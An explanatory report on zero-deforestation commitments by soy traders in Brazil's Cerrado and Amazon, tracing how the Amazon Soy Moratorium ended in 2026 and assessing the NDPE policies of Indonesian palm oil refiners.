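Traders and ABIOVE also argued that soy caused too little of the clearing to justify a ban. One industry interviewee told Brandão and colleagues that 90 percent of the deforestation in the reports companies received was unrelated to soy. The industry had lacked the maps to answer Greenpeace in 2006, but by 2017 it had its own. Its figure depends on the method, because its analysts did not count soy as a cause of clearing if the land was used as pasture first. Academic researchers, by contrast, often allow five years between clearing and the first soy crop.

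Brazil's soy customers had also changed. Around 2006, Europe took 64 percent of Brazil's soymeal exports and 38 percent of its bean exports. By the time of the Cerrado talks, China took 83 percent of the beans and the European Union 6 to 9 percent. European importers wrote to ABIOVE threatening to boycott Brazilian soy, but they never did. Extending the Amazon pact to the Cerrado had some support even in China, where the chairman of the trader COFCO called for it in 2019.

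Aprosoja, the main association of soy growers, threatened to take the traders' association, ABIOVE, to Brazil's competition authority over the Amazon pact. One interviewee called the threat "a demonstration of power to curb the Cerrado agreement". Senior officials in Bolsonaro's government also called the pact illegal. Pressing for a Cerrado agreement could therefore have endangered the Amazon pact, and the companies chose to keep quiet.

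Brandão and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 15 of them from the private sector. Traders had an interest in blaming the farmers, the government or an empty fund, and interviews held years later cannot establish how much each reason mattered at the time. But trade data and the Forest Code confirm that Europe had lost market share and that farmers had more land they could legally clear.

### Promises made one company at a time

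While the talks continued, the traders made individual promises. Zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues found that companies with a zero-deforestation commitment handled 46.5 percent of the soy exported from the Cerrado in 2017, up from none in 2013. The increase came from new promises, since the companies that made them had not gained market share. By the opening section's reasoning, buyers without a commitment could still have taken more than half of the crop.

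In 2019, large traders launched the Soft Commodities Forum to report jointly on their Cerrado soy. Its members had bought 56.2 percent of the region's soy exports between 2006 and 2017. But the forum at first monitored only 25 municipalities, which supplied 25.3 percent of the members' Cerrado soy, so the monitored purchases came to about 14 percent of the region's exports. The forum also set no common cut-off date, so a farm that one member refused could still meet another's standard.

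The forum later expanded its reporting to 61 municipalities and included soy bought through middlemen. Tired Earth, an environmental news site, reports that these municipalities account for 70 percent of the area at risk of clearing for soy. According to Agrosatelite's *Cerrado Soy Dynamics with Focus on the 61 Priority Municipalities* (2022), 884,000 hectares of soy grew in 2021/22 on land cleared since 2014. Of that area, 61.5 percent lay in the 61 municipalities, which leaves about 340,000 hectares outside them. The members also planned to pay farmers to keep native vegetation, according to FoodNavigator-LATAM's *Global soy exporters adopt new measures to cut deforestation in Brazil’s Cerrado* (2022), so part of the failed compensation plan survived without the ban.

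At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, more than 100 governments promised to end deforestation by 2030, and large agricultural traders promised a joint plan, which fourteen companies published a year later. The soy traders among them pledged to end deforestation for soy by 2025 in the Amazon, the Cerrado and the Chaco, a dry forest region further south. The deadline for other native vegetation was 2030, which matters in the Cerrado because much of this savannah is shrub or grass. Each company could choose its own cut-off date, no later than 2025. The campaign group Mighty Earth objected that clearing could continue until 2025.

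Three smaller soy processors, CJ Selecta, Caramuru and Imcopa, accepted a stricter rule and promised not to trade soy from land cleared anywhere in Brazil after August 2020, according to Trade magazin's *Brazil Soy Firms Commit To Zero Deforestation From 2020*. A fixed cut-off date was therefore commercially possible for some exporters, but farmers they turned away could still sell to the large traders.

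### Where the traders kept buying

To test whether the promises changed anything, zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues used Trase data to link soy exports to municipalities from 2006 to 2017. They measured the area of soy in each municipality that grew on land cleared within the previous five years. If a trader exported 30 percent of a municipality's soy, they assigned that trader 30 percent of the area. They divided each trader's total by its tonnage to get its "deforestation risk", in hectares per thousand tonnes.

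| Trader | Year of promise | Date set for ending deforestation | Deforestation risk in the Cerrado up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargill | 2014 | 2030 | Near the market average, with no clear improvement |
| Bunge | 2015 | 2020 to 2025 | At or above the average, with no marked improvement |
| ADM | 2015 | None | Near or below the average, with no change after the promise |
| Amaggi | 2017 | None | Below the average long before the promise |
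| Louis Dreyfus | 2018 | None | Below the average long before the promise |
| Glencore | 2019 | None | Low, but rising since 2010 |

Only the first three promises were old enough to assess, and none had a visible effect. The test is harsh, however, because soy counted in 2017 could be growing on land cleared in 2013, before any of these companies had made a promise. The method also gives a trader no credit for refusing an offending farm if a rival in the same municipality buys the crop. Zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a refusal saves no forest. They add that about half to two-thirds of the soy came from municipalities with three or fewer buyers, where the estimates should be more reliable.

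The companies' own reports suggest that they refused few farms. Bunge reported flagging 98 monitored farms for deforestation in 2017/18 and suspending nine of them. ADM reported having boundary maps for all its supplier farms in 13 priority municipalities, but did not say how many farms broke its policy or what it did about them.

Traders' deforestation risk depended more on where they had built than on what they had pledged. Bunge operated two soy-crushing plants and a refinery in Matopiba, where most of the clearing for soy took place. A crushing plant needs beans from nearby farms for decades, so its owner keeps buying there whether or not farmers are still clearing land. Researchers call this persistence of trading relationships stickiness. Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus had low risk because they bought mainly in older farming areas with little left to clear. Glencore owned few silos, and its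 sources shifted from year to year.

Stickiness both helps and hinders a campaign. A trader tied to a frontier cannot easily leave it, so it has a lasting relationship with the local farmers and some power to set conditions. But to use that power, it has to turn away soy that its plant needs, and a rival may buy that soy instead.

Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus also operated in Matopiba through ALZ Grãos, a joint venture they set up in 2009. It owns silos and a share in port capacity, and exported 0.4 to 1.2 million tonnes a year. Including its purchases raises the area of recently cleared land associated with each company in 2017, fivefold for Amaggi and tenfold for Louis Dreyfus. Both companies had deforestation commitments but partly owned a trader that handled soy outside them.

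Public pressure on individual companies may still have reduced clearing in other ways. In the working paper *Making a Difference?*, Oberthür compares Brazilian municipalities that sold more to companies targeted by environmental campaigns with those that sold less to them. He estimates that the campaigns reduced forest and savannah loss in the sample by about 19 percent. Most of the effect came from less clearing for cattle, so the study is weak evidence that the soy traders' promises worked.

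### How much a real refusal might have saved

In *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness*, Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022) give the most direct estimate of the effect of not enforcing the promises. They combined yearly data on where each trader bought its soy with data on forest loss and on which traders had commitments. They compared Amazon municipalities where the pact's signatories controlled the market with those where they did not, and concluded that the pact reduced direct clearing for soy by 57 percent between 2006 and 2015 in the first group.

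Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022), which includes interviews with two of the researchers, gives the threshold for control as more than half of the buyers. This could mean more than half of the companies or more than half of the amount they bought, and the two can differ widely where one large trader competes with several small ones.

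Gollnow and colleagues applied the effect they had measured in the Amazon to the Cerrado, where seven companies with 66 percent of the soy had made commitments but not fully carried them out. They estimated that direct clearing for soy would have been 46 percent lower if the companies had enforced their commitments as effectively as in the Amazon. But more than half of the forest suitable for soy was not covered by any commitment, often because smaller traders had made none.

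A 46 percent cut in clearing for soy would have reduced all clearing in the Cerrado by only about 5 percent, which suggests that direct conversion to soy made up about 11 percent of the total. The industry's claim that 90 percent of the clearing had nothing to do with soy is therefore plausible if only direct conversion counts. This excludes clearing by ranchers who sell pasture to soy growers and then clear new land elsewhere.

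The same distinction explains the modest figures for the Amazon. In a press release on Gollnow and colleagues' research, the University of Cambridge puts the area saved there at 2,300 square kilometres, or 1.6 percent of the clearing between 2006 and 2015. Heilmayr and colleagues estimate 1.8 million hectares (18,000 square kilometres), almost eight times as much. They counted all clearing on land suited to soy, including clearing for cattle, whereas Gollnow and colleagues counted only forest that became soy fields.

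The estimate for the Cerrado is probably too optimistic. Soy on land cleared since 2014 covered 884,000 hectares in 2021/22. That was less than 8 percent of the region's soy area, which was already 11.7 million hectares in the mid-2000s and has grown since. If the commitments covered 66 percent of the crop, outside buyers could have taken the other 34 percent, more than four times what they needed to absorb all the soy from recently cleared land. Refusing to buy that soy could therefore have worked only where the committed companies had little local competition.

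Such places existed, but fewer than in the Amazon. According to a summary of the paper by TABLE, a research platform on food systems, the researchers attribute the weak commitments in the Cerrado partly to its more competitive market. An effect measured under a pact with 90 percent coverage may not apply to a region with 66 percent coverage, even in municipalities where committed companies hold the same share.

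The economic simulation by Villoria and colleagues gives a much smaller saving. It treats forest as protected only where committed companies hold at least 75 percent of the local market. Enforcing every existing promise across Brazil from 2011 to 2016 would have raised the protected share only from 10 percent, under the Amazon pact, to 13 percent. The net saving in the Cerrado would have been about 39,000 hectares, or 8,000 a year. An earlier projection for 2020 to 2050, which assumed uniform enforcement across the region, gave about 120,000 hectares a year.

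Leakage within Brazil would have cancelled 47 percent of the combined saving. Very little clearing would have moved abroad, because in the model American farmers make up most of the lost soy on existing farmland. But the Amazon pact may have added to clearing in the Cerrado. Brandão and colleagues cite an estimate from Villoria's work that 16.4 percent of the clearing avoided in the Amazon moved there, which would be about 67,000 hectares.

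In the model, deforestation falls further when importing countries impose the rule. If every company exporting to the European Union had removed deforestation from all its Brazilian soy, this would have prevented a net 419,000 hectares of deforestation across Brazil, compared with 306,000 under the voluntary commitments. A rule for exporters to China gives almost the same result, since most traders sell to both markets. These results depend on each company removing deforestation from its whole supply. A trader that can send deforestation-free soy to Europe and the rest to China need not refuse any supplier. Europe buys less than a tenth of Brazil's soy exports, so there is plenty of deforestation-free soy to send there.

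### The commitments in 2025 and 2026

In December 2023, Cargill brought forward its deadline for ending deforestation and other conversion of native vegetation in its South American soy supply from 2030 to 2025. By the time the new deadline passed, campaigners were accusing it of retreating. *No zero, just deforestation* (2026), a joint assessment by the Brazilian consumer association Idec and the campaign group Mighty Earth, concludes that Cargill had weakened or obscured its cut-off dates and the years against which it measures progress.

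Of the seven soy traders that Idec and Mighty Earth assessed, only Louis Dreyfus answered their August 2025 questionnaire, and its reply had little substance. Cargill was among those that did not answer. The two organisations therefore scored the traders mainly on published policies and reports, so a company that enforces its policy without publicising it could score worse than one that publishes more but does less to enforce its policy.

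They ranked Amaggi and COFCO highest among the traders, though they found Amaggi's results geographically limited and COFCO weak at tracing soy bought through middlemen. ALZ Grãos, a joint venture co-owned by Amaggi, came last, with no clear policy on deforestation or conversion. It was the only one of the seven that had never signed the Amazon pact.

ABIOVE has since adopted a joint rule for the Cerrado that excludes only soy from illegally cleared land. The European Union's deforestation regulation sets a cut-off date of 2020 and also covers legal clearing, but Brandão and colleagues point out that it leaves out wooded land that does not count as forest. A farmer with a permit to plough up open savannah can therefore comply with both rules.

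## How the soy pact came apart in 2026

The Amazon Soy Moratorium ended because a state government made membership too expensive for the traders, not because farmers had found a way round it. In October 2024, Mato Grosso, the Amazon's main soy-growing state, passed a law withdrawing tax breaks from companies that took part. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and four days later ABIOVE announced that it was leaving the pact. By July, the pact's website listed no companies.

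Campaigners had reached thousands of farms through a few traders, and the same concentration helped the pact's opponents. They only had to threaten the income of about thirty companies, rather than win over consumers or build rival silos and ports. Seven of those companies received about 95 percent of the tax breaks at stake.

### The Mato Grosso law

The law denies tax incentives and public land to companies that join any agreement or commitment restricting farm expansion in areas that no specific environmental law protects. It exempts sales that must meet stricter rules in the destination country. A trader therefore keeps its tax breaks if it refuses soy from a legally cleared field to comply with the European Union's deforestation regulation, but loses them if it refuses the same soy under a voluntary pact.

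Every deputy in the state assembly voted for the law except two from the Workers' Party, who abstained, according to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news site. IHU (2024), a university institute's news service, reported that the governor defended the law on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that Brazil's environmental laws were already the strictest in the world. Rondônia, another soy state in the Amazon, passed a similar law.

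The farmers had a real grievance. A farmer who got a permit after July 2008, cleared the 20 percent of the property that the Forest Code allows, and planted soy there could no longer sell any soy to the signatories. The federal government later endorsed this rule, but no legislature had passed it, and the traders had not asked farmers to help write it.

The rule was also affecting more farmers, because the cut-off date stayed fixed while clearing continued. The pact's monitors found 249,978 hectares of soy in breach in the 2022/23 season, or 3.4 percent of the Amazon's soy area. This was almost four times the 64,316 hectares in the earlier count. Bandeira (2025) gives the figure in *Moratória da Soja versus Incentivos Fiscais*, a report for the state's audit court. Bandeira thinks it reasonable to assume that farmers had cleared most of this land legally, but offers no data. Rausch and colleagues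 write that most Amazon clearing since 2008 broke the Forest Code. That covers all clearing, not just the land that became soy fields, so it doesn't settle whether farmers cleared most of the soy land legally.

Rausch and colleagues also argue that farmers had little to gain from ending the pact. They estimate that soy farms in the Amazon contain only about 60,000 hectares of forest that the owners could still clear legally, while the same farms have 1.7 million hectares of long-cleared land on which they could have expanded soy under the pact. They infer that much of the opposition came from people hoping to profit from new frontier land. That may be so, but a farmer whose whole crop the traders refused had reason to oppose the pact even if the average farm had little to gain from ending it.

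Before the Supreme Court (STF), the state argued that its law did not forbid anyone from joining the pact and only determined who should receive public money and land. The state said it wanted to use both to help poorer municipalities in the Amazon region. Justice Flávio Dino summarised this defence in his opinion in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*. The development argument is weaker than the legal one, because TCE-MT, the state's audit court, found that the tax incentives had not reduced regional inequality. In 2023, 31 of the state's 141 municipalities received 73 percent of the incentives it granted through development programmes, while the 75 that received least shared about 1 percent.

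Left-wing parties challenged the law, and Dino suspended it in December 2024. On 28 April 2025, he partly reversed his decision and let the main article take effect at the start of 2026. The traders then had eight months to choose between the pact and their tax breaks.

### The money at stake

Bandeira calculated the tax breaks that Mato Grosso gave to the pact's signatories from 2020 to 2023.

| Company | Tax breaks, 2020–2023 (million reais) | Yearly average (million reais) | Share of signatories' total |
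|---|---|---|---|
| Bunge | 1,513 | 378 | 31.7 percent |
| ADM | 1,140 | 285 | 23.9 percent |
| COFCO | 627 | 157 | 13.1 percent |
| Cargill | 616 | 154 | 12.9 percent |
| Amaggi | 264 | 66 | 5.5 percent |
| Fiagril | 204 | 51 | 4.3 percent |
| Caramuru | 180 | 45 | 3.8 percent |
| Louis Dreyfus | 55 | 14 | 1.2 percent |
| All signatories | 4,768 | 1,192 | 100 percent |

Two very different sums have circulated in the debate. The press has mostly used 4.7 billion reais. *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) used this figure shortly before the Supreme Court's ruling. Some reports spread it over 2019 to 2024 and attribute about 1.5 billion to ADM, the same as to Bunge, while Bandeira's table covers four years and attributes 1.1 billion to ADM. Aprosoja-MT, the association of Mato Grosso's soy growers, has spoken of 4 billion reais a year.

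The audit court's figures make the association's number of 4 billion reais very unlikely. In 2023, companies in all industries received a total of 4.53 billion through the state's incentive programmes, and the signatories would have needed almost nine-tenths of that. Their tax breaks that year came to about 1.2 billion, and from 2019 to 2023 they received 27 percent of the money from the largest programme. The 4 billion may be a total for several years, or for all companies.

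About 87 percent of the signatories' tax breaks went to agricultural processing. IHU reports that processors could get up to 50 percent off state sales tax on the soy meal and oil they sold. A company cannot move a crushing plant to another state when the tax rules change, so the expensive plants that keep newcomers out of the soy trade also left their owners exposed to the state government's decisions.

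Mato Grosso could also threaten traders' business outside the Amazon. Much of the state lies in the Cerrado, where the pact did not apply, but the tax breaks covered processing statewide, so a trader that stayed in the pact would have lost them on Cerrado soy too.

Companies outside the pact would have kept their tax benefits, which Aprosoja-MT's president pointed out would let them offer farmers better prices. A tax advantage helps an outside buyer compete for every farmer's crop, not only for the discounted soy that signatories refuse. Even if every signatory had stayed, the pact would probably have covered a smaller share of the soy as subsidised rivals grew.

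### What the pact was worth to the traders

Before the law, membership had cost the traders little. At three tonnes per hectare, the fields in breach of the pact in 2022/23 produced about 750,000 tonnes of soy. If traders earn $20 a tonne, an invented and probably generous margin, refusing all of it would have cost them $15 million a year together. The tax breaks they stood to lose under the law were worth about $240 million a year, at five reais to the dollar.

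The benefits are harder to value. Rausch and colleagues list protection from reputational damage, access to buyers with strict standards, and the shared monitoring system. To outweigh the tax breaks, these would have had to be worth about $34 a tonne on the 7 million tonnes that the signatories bought in the region in 2022, or more than 8 percent of a price of $400 a tonne. That seems unlikely now that Europe, the market where campaigners had the most influence, buys so little of Brazil's soy.

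The traders could also leave without giving up all the benefits. Most of those that left still had their own public commitments. Superinteressante's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* reports that ABIOVE, on leaving, said it would keep controls against deforestation because European buyers required them. In the same article, Tiago Reis, an analyst at WWF-Brazil and a co-author of Rausch and colleagues' paper, expects the market to split. Deforestation-free soy would go to the European Union, which he says takes about 15 percent of Brazil's output, and the rest would go to Brazilian and Asian buyers without controls.

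Louis Dreyfus received only 14 million reais a year, much less than Bunge or ADM, so the tax law by itself gave it little reason to leave. But once its larger rivals had left, it would have been turning away soy that they were free to buy, and its refusal would have protected almost no forest.

### Why the pact looked like a cartel

The pact's opponents also turned to competition law. On 18 August 2025, the investigative arm of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against ABIOVE, the grain exporters' association ANEC and about 30 companies. The complaint came from the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress, whose president is a cattle rancher, according to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*. Aprosoja-MT and the national farmers' confederation supported it.

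A cartel of buyers underpays its suppliers, just as a cartel of sellers overcharges its customers. Suppose three traders each own a silo in the same town. If only one refuses a farm's soy, the farmer can sell to the other two, and competition between them limits any discount. If all three agree to refuse it, the farmer must haul the crop to another town or accept whatever the remaining buyers offer. Competition authorities call this a collective boycott. The effect on the farmer is the same whether the traders want to protect a forest or punish a supplier who asked for more money.

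The complaint therefore targeted the features that had made the pact work: high market coverage, a shared list and the refusal of a farm's entire harvest. A pact covering 20 percent of the market would have worried a competition authority much less, but it would also have protected very little forest.

CADE also objected to the companies sharing information. Its investigators ordered the pact's working group to stop auditing purchases, sharing commercial data and circulating the list of barred farms. At a later hearing, CADE commissioner Carlos Jacques argued that sharing data on suppliers and sales volumes could harm competition even if the companies never discussed prices. A trader that knows where its rivals buy, and how much, can avoid bidding against them. The list reveals much less, so an independent body might have been able to run it without showing traders their rivals' purchases.

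The companies faced fines of up to 20 percent of a year's turnover. A federal court suspended the investigators' order within days, and on 30 September CADE's tribunal put it on hold until the end of the year, so it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as the tax law. But in November, Dino suspended every case about the pact, including CADE's. So when ABIOVE left in January, the tax law was in force but CADE's order was not. Repórter Brasil (2026), an investigative news organisation, reports that ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing tax breaks, though the threat of fines may also have influenced the companies.

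### Whether farmers received lower prices

The price comparison by Rausch and colleagues is good evidence that the pact did not create a separate, cheaper market for Amazon soy. It cannot rule out every kind of collusion, because the same large traders buy on both sides of the boundary. If sharing information had helped them pay less everywhere, prices would have fallen in both areas and the comparison would not have detected it. The traders would have had a motive to do this, but no published account of the case describes evidence that they did.

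The price test also does not settle the boycott charge, because it used average prices. Proving harm to the farmers barred by the list would require comparing the prices they received with those received by similar farms nearby. CADE's investigators also left the alleged harm unclear. Their announcement referred to prices above the competitive level, but a cartel of buyers would be expected to push prices down.

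### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 12 August 2026, the Supreme Court upheld both the pact and the state laws that had led the traders to leave it. Dino wrote the winning opinion, which he called an "idea of balance". He argued that companies may choose whose soy they buy and that states may choose which companies receive incentives. The court ordered an end to all cases challenging the pact's legality.

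Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*, reports the positions of nine justices. Four joined Dino in full. The court's president, Edson Fachin, agreed that the pact was lawful but would have struck down the restrictions, because he thought a state should not use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Dias Toffoli and two others thought the court should leave the pact's legality to CADE. The court also required states to wait 90 days or until the following year, depending on the case, before imposing such restrictions.

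Greenpeace Brazil, which had taken part in the case, called it contradictory to recognise the pact's environmental importance while upholding laws that weaken it. The two parts of the ruling are legally consistent, because a right to refuse soy does not include a right to tax breaks. But the traders faced the same commercial choice as in January. They could rejoin the pact if they gave up about 1.2 billion reais a year between them.

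ABIOVE welcomed the ruling for ending years of legal uncertainty but referred to the pact in the past tense, according to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). AP considered a revival unlikely.

CADE's tribunal dismissed the cartel case in September 2026 without deciding whether the pact had broken competition law. Aprosoja-MT asked it to reconsider, arguing that some of the companies' conduct deserved separate investigation and that CADE should preserve and disclose the evidence it had gathered. On 7 October, the tribunal rejected the request, closed the case for good and fined the association 250,000 reais for using repeated motions to delay it. A week later, a federal court suspended collection of the fine because the amount appeared to exceed a legal limit. *Soy Moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Lefosse, notes that the suspension does not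 reopen the case.

The soy traders therefore no longer face fines over the pact. But the Supreme Court approved only one particular agreement, and CADE never explained when competitors in other industries may jointly refuse suppliers for environmental reasons.

The Mato Grosso law has also drawn Brazil into a trade dispute. In June 2026, the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited it in a decision supporting a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, according to Rausch and colleagues. The United States argues that states that punish voluntary pledges remove a private incentive to limit deforestation, which gives Brazilian exporters an unfair advantage. The tariff gives Brazil's federal government a reason to oppose such laws, but much of its cost would fall on exporters outside Mato Grosso. American farmers also compete with Brazil's for soy customers, so the United States can't exert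 the pressure European buyers did in 2006.

### Possible replacements

Rausch and colleagues propose that the government publish a list of farms with no clearing since July 2008. A 2023 decree already allows the environment ministry to do this. A public list would answer part of CADE's objection, because the traders would not have to collect or exchange the information themselves. But they could still lose their tax breaks if they jointly promised to buy only from farms on the list.

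The soy industry prefers stronger enforcement of the Forest Code. In Pará, federal prosecutors already run the Green Grains Protocol, under which each trader checks its purchases for illegal clearing and hires auditors to examine a sample. Such a scheme could help, since as many as a quarter of soy properties contain illegal clearings. But it lets farmers sell soy from legally cleared forest, and a farmer who has broken the code can sometimes bring the property back into compliance and sell again. The pact indefinitely barred soy from land cleared after July 2008.

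### What the forest may lose

Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the pact will cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing in the Amazon over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. The middle estimate equals 17 percent of all clearing in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. The extra clearing would release about 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly Canada's annual emissions.

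The forecast uses the earlier triple-difference estimate of how much the pact slowed clearing to project what would happen without it. The result is about 140,000 hectares of additional clearing a year, compared with the 180,000 a year that the earlier study credited the pact with preventing in its first decade. This assumes that ending the pact will raise clearing in much the same way as starting it reduced clearing. The effect may differ if European rules and the traders' own policies still discourage some farmers. The forecast also leaves out the region's growing biofuel industry, which could increase demand for soy.

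A large increase in clearing is consistent with the paper's claim that soy farmers gain little from the pact's end, because the incentive to clear lies outside existing soy farms. People clear forest partly in the hope of selling the land later, and the land is worth more if the next owner can grow soy on it and sell the crop to the large traders. Private properties contain 9.1 million hectares of forest that is suitable for soy and that owners could clear legally. Another 28.7 million hectares lie in public forests without a designated purpose, where land speculators often clear illegally.

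The net loss for Brazil as a whole could be smaller. Villoria and colleagues used an economic simulation to estimate leakage within the country at 53 percent. If the end of the pact fully reversed that leakage, the net loss would be about 660,000 hectares. This adjustment is rough because it combines results from two very different methods.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Besides Reis's position at WWF-Brazil, the paper received money from WWF-Switzerland, and two of its authors had helped produce the earlier estimate that the forecast builds on. WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil belonged to the pact's working group and took part in the Supreme Court case. The paper discloses the funding and the two groups' roles, and the researchers have published their data and code.

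A farming organisation opposed to the pact submitted a study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation, which concluded that the pact had not reduced deforestation. Experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil disputed the study's methods. The earlier triple-difference estimate deserves more weight, because its method removes much of the effect of federal policy and crop prices.

Clearing in the Amazon was at a record low in early 2026, but this does not yet count against the forecast. The traders left in January, during the rainy season, when people clear little forest, and soy may not appear on new clearings for several years. Clearing could also fall under strict federal enforcement and still be higher than it would have been with the pact, which is the comparison that matters for the forecast. Testing the forecast will take several years of data on soy-suitable forest in the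 Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado.

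## Palm oil in Indonesia: a few refiners supplied by a thousand mills

Palm oil companies never signed a joint agreement like the Amazon Soy Moratorium. In Indonesia, the world's largest producer, each big refiner wrote its own policy, usually called "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE). These policies bar suppliers from clearing forest, planting on peatland, or exploiting workers and local communities. Companies with deforestation commitments handle more than four-fifths of the country's exports, and most of the largest growers comply. Whether the policies saved any forest is much less certain, because growers outside them cut back on clearing at about the same time.

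### Who owns the plantations, mills and refineries

Palm fruit goes from the plantation to a mill, which presses it into crude palm oil. A refinery then turns the crude oil into ingredients for food, cosmetics and fuel. Trase's *Corporate ownership and dominance of Indonesia’s palm oil supply chains* (2020) counts the owners at each stage, treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as one corporate group.

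| Stage | Size | Companies | Corporate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations | 16.8 million hectares | 1,739 | 187 |
| Mills | 1,093 mills | 874 | 178 |
| Refineries | 85 refineries | 57 | 25 |
| Exports | 61 ports | 352 | 55 |

Ownership is more concentrated in refining than in milling. The ten largest mill owners have only a quarter of milling capacity, while three groups, Wilmar, Musim Mas and Sinar Mas, own 54 percent of refining capacity. According to Trase, this is probably because a refinery takes more capital than a mill.

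Wilmar, a Singaporean group, could refine 13.18 million tonnes of crude palm oil a year in Indonesia, but its own mills could produce only 2.71 million. Even if those mills ran at full capacity and sold only to Wilmar, they would supply about a fifth of its refining capacity. Using the rest would require more than 10 million tonnes from other companies' mills, a quarter of Indonesia's 2018 output. Actual purchases are probably smaller, since many refineries run below capacity.

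Independent mills need a refinery to sell to, so Wilmar can set conditions for growers whose land it does not own. But it relies on those mills to report where their fruit comes from. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) found that the average refining company bought from 138 mills a year. Sinar Mas depends less on outside mills, with 4.42 million tonnes of milling capacity for 4.73 million tonnes of refining capacity.

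Indonesia's mills also have far more capacity than they use. They could produce about 85 million tonnes of palm oil a year, but they produced 41 million in 2018. A mill running at half capacity has a strong incentive to take whatever fruit arrives, including fruit that a more careful mill has turned away. Trase sees the spare capacity as a sign that companies planned to expand their plantations.

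### How a refiner's policy reaches a grower

Enforcement starts with a refiner publishing the location and parent company of each mill it buys from. Ideally, the refiner also traces the fruit back to the plantation. Campaigners can then compare plantation maps with satellite images. Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry’s antideforestation pledges* (2026) describes how Mighty Earth does this with high-resolution images and sends alerts to more than two dozen of the largest palm oil companies.

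When an alert concerns one of its suppliers, the refiner opens a grievance, a case file that records the allegation, the refiner's response and the outcome. It then contacts the grower and suspends trade if the talks fail. Since January 2019, Wilmar has instead suspended trade before talks begin. A suspended grower may return if it stops clearing and agrees to compensate for the damage. But not all the main refiners had rules for re-entry by 2020 (ten Kate, Kuepper and Piotrowski, *NDPE Policies Cover 83% of Palm Oil Refineries; Implementation at 78%*, 2020).

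In 2018, the refiner IFFCO dropped two growers that had repeatedly broken its policy. One, Austindo Nusantara Jaya, adopted an NDPE policy the following year, though by April 2020 it had no plan to compensate for its earlier clearing. The other, Sawit Sumbermas Sarana, sold 86 percent of its output in the first nine months of 2019 to a new refinery that it had corporate ties to. A grower with enough money can therefore set up its own way to sell palm oil after a refiner drops it.

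The same pattern appears among Indonesia's 21 largest growers. Seven owned no refinery and sold mainly to refiners with NDPE policies, and all seven had largely stopped clearing forest and peatland. The five growers that ten Kate and colleagues still considered a large deforestation risk all owned refining capacity. Twenty-one companies are too few to prove that refinery ownership made the difference, but this is the pattern one would expect if the threat of suspension worked.

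### How much of the trade the policies cover

Wilmar was the first company to adopt an NDPE policy, at the end of 2013. By November 2017, refiners with such policies had 74 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, the second-largest producer. By April 2020, after six more groups adopted them, the share was 83 percent. Some of these companies neither published a list of their mills nor ran a working grievance system, and the share is 78 percent without them.

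Zero-deforestation commitments cover a similar share of Indonesia's exports. Trase's *New insights on Indonesian palm oil exports, 2013–2018* reports that companies with some form of commitment handled 86 percent of exports in 2018. Trase's *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation*, a 2024 analysis of data up to 2022, puts the share at just over 85 percent. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), the top four exporters' share fell from 68 percent in 2015 to 59 percent in 2020, and the fastest-growing smaller traders often lacked strong commitments.

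By the arithmetic in the opening section, coverage of 78 to 83 percent is too low to leave oil from new plantations unsold. Between 2018 and 2022, companies cleared about 32,000 hectares of forest a year for industrial plantations, or 0.2 percent of the area under oil palm. Land cleared over ten years at that rate would supply about 2 percent of the crop, assuming average yields. If refiners buy in proportion to their capacity, those outside the policies could buy roughly ten times that amount.

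As with soy in the Amazon, a refiner's refusal to buy can have more effect than this suggests, because refiners usually suspend a whole corporate group and a remote mill may have no other refiner within reach. Still, refiners without an NDPE policy could take palm oil from some very large offenders. BEST Group, Darmex Agro and Tunas Baru Lampung, which all grow and refine palm oil and had no such policy in 2020, together produced about 1.8 million tonnes of crude palm oil a year, or 4 percent of national output.

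### Whether the policies reduced clearing

Forest loss for industrial palm oil fell after companies made their promises, and in 2018 to 2022 it was 18 percent of its level in 2008 to 2012. To isolate the policies' effect, Stigler and colleagues compared concessions (areas that companies hold for plantations) that supplied companies that had made zero-deforestation commitments with concessions that supplied companies that had not.

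They linked concessions to companies in two ways, by the owner of the mill that took the fruit and by the refining company that was the mill's main buyer. The table gives the average share of forest that growers cleared for industrial palm oil each year.

| Link and type of company | Concessions | Clearing per year, 2001–2012 | Clearing per year, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner with a commitment | 328 | 7.10 percent | 0.48 percent |
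| Mill owner without one | 164 | 7.12 percent | 0.62 percent |
| Refiner with a commitment | 204 | 8.42 percent | 0.42 percent |
| Refiner without one | 27 | 9.56 percent | 1.06 percent |

Suppliers of committed companies had nearly stopped clearing forest, so compliance was high. But clearing had fallen almost as far among other suppliers. When the researchers grouped suppliers by the mill owner's commitments, clearing fell by 0.12 percentage points more among suppliers of committed companies. When they used the refiner's commitments instead, it fell by half a percentage point less. Neither difference could be distinguished from chance, and the researchers conclude that the commitments had no additional effect in this period.

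They suggest three other reasons for the decline. By 2012, growers had already cleared most of the forest in these concessions, and only about a tenth of the area was still forested. Palm oil prices were much lower in 2018 to 2020 than in 2001 to 2012, so growers could expect less profit from new plantations. The government also stopped granting new concessions in primary forest and on peatland in 2011, banned clearing on deep peat in 2016, and suspended new plantation permits from 2018 to 2021. Other researchers have questioned how well the 2011 measure worked.

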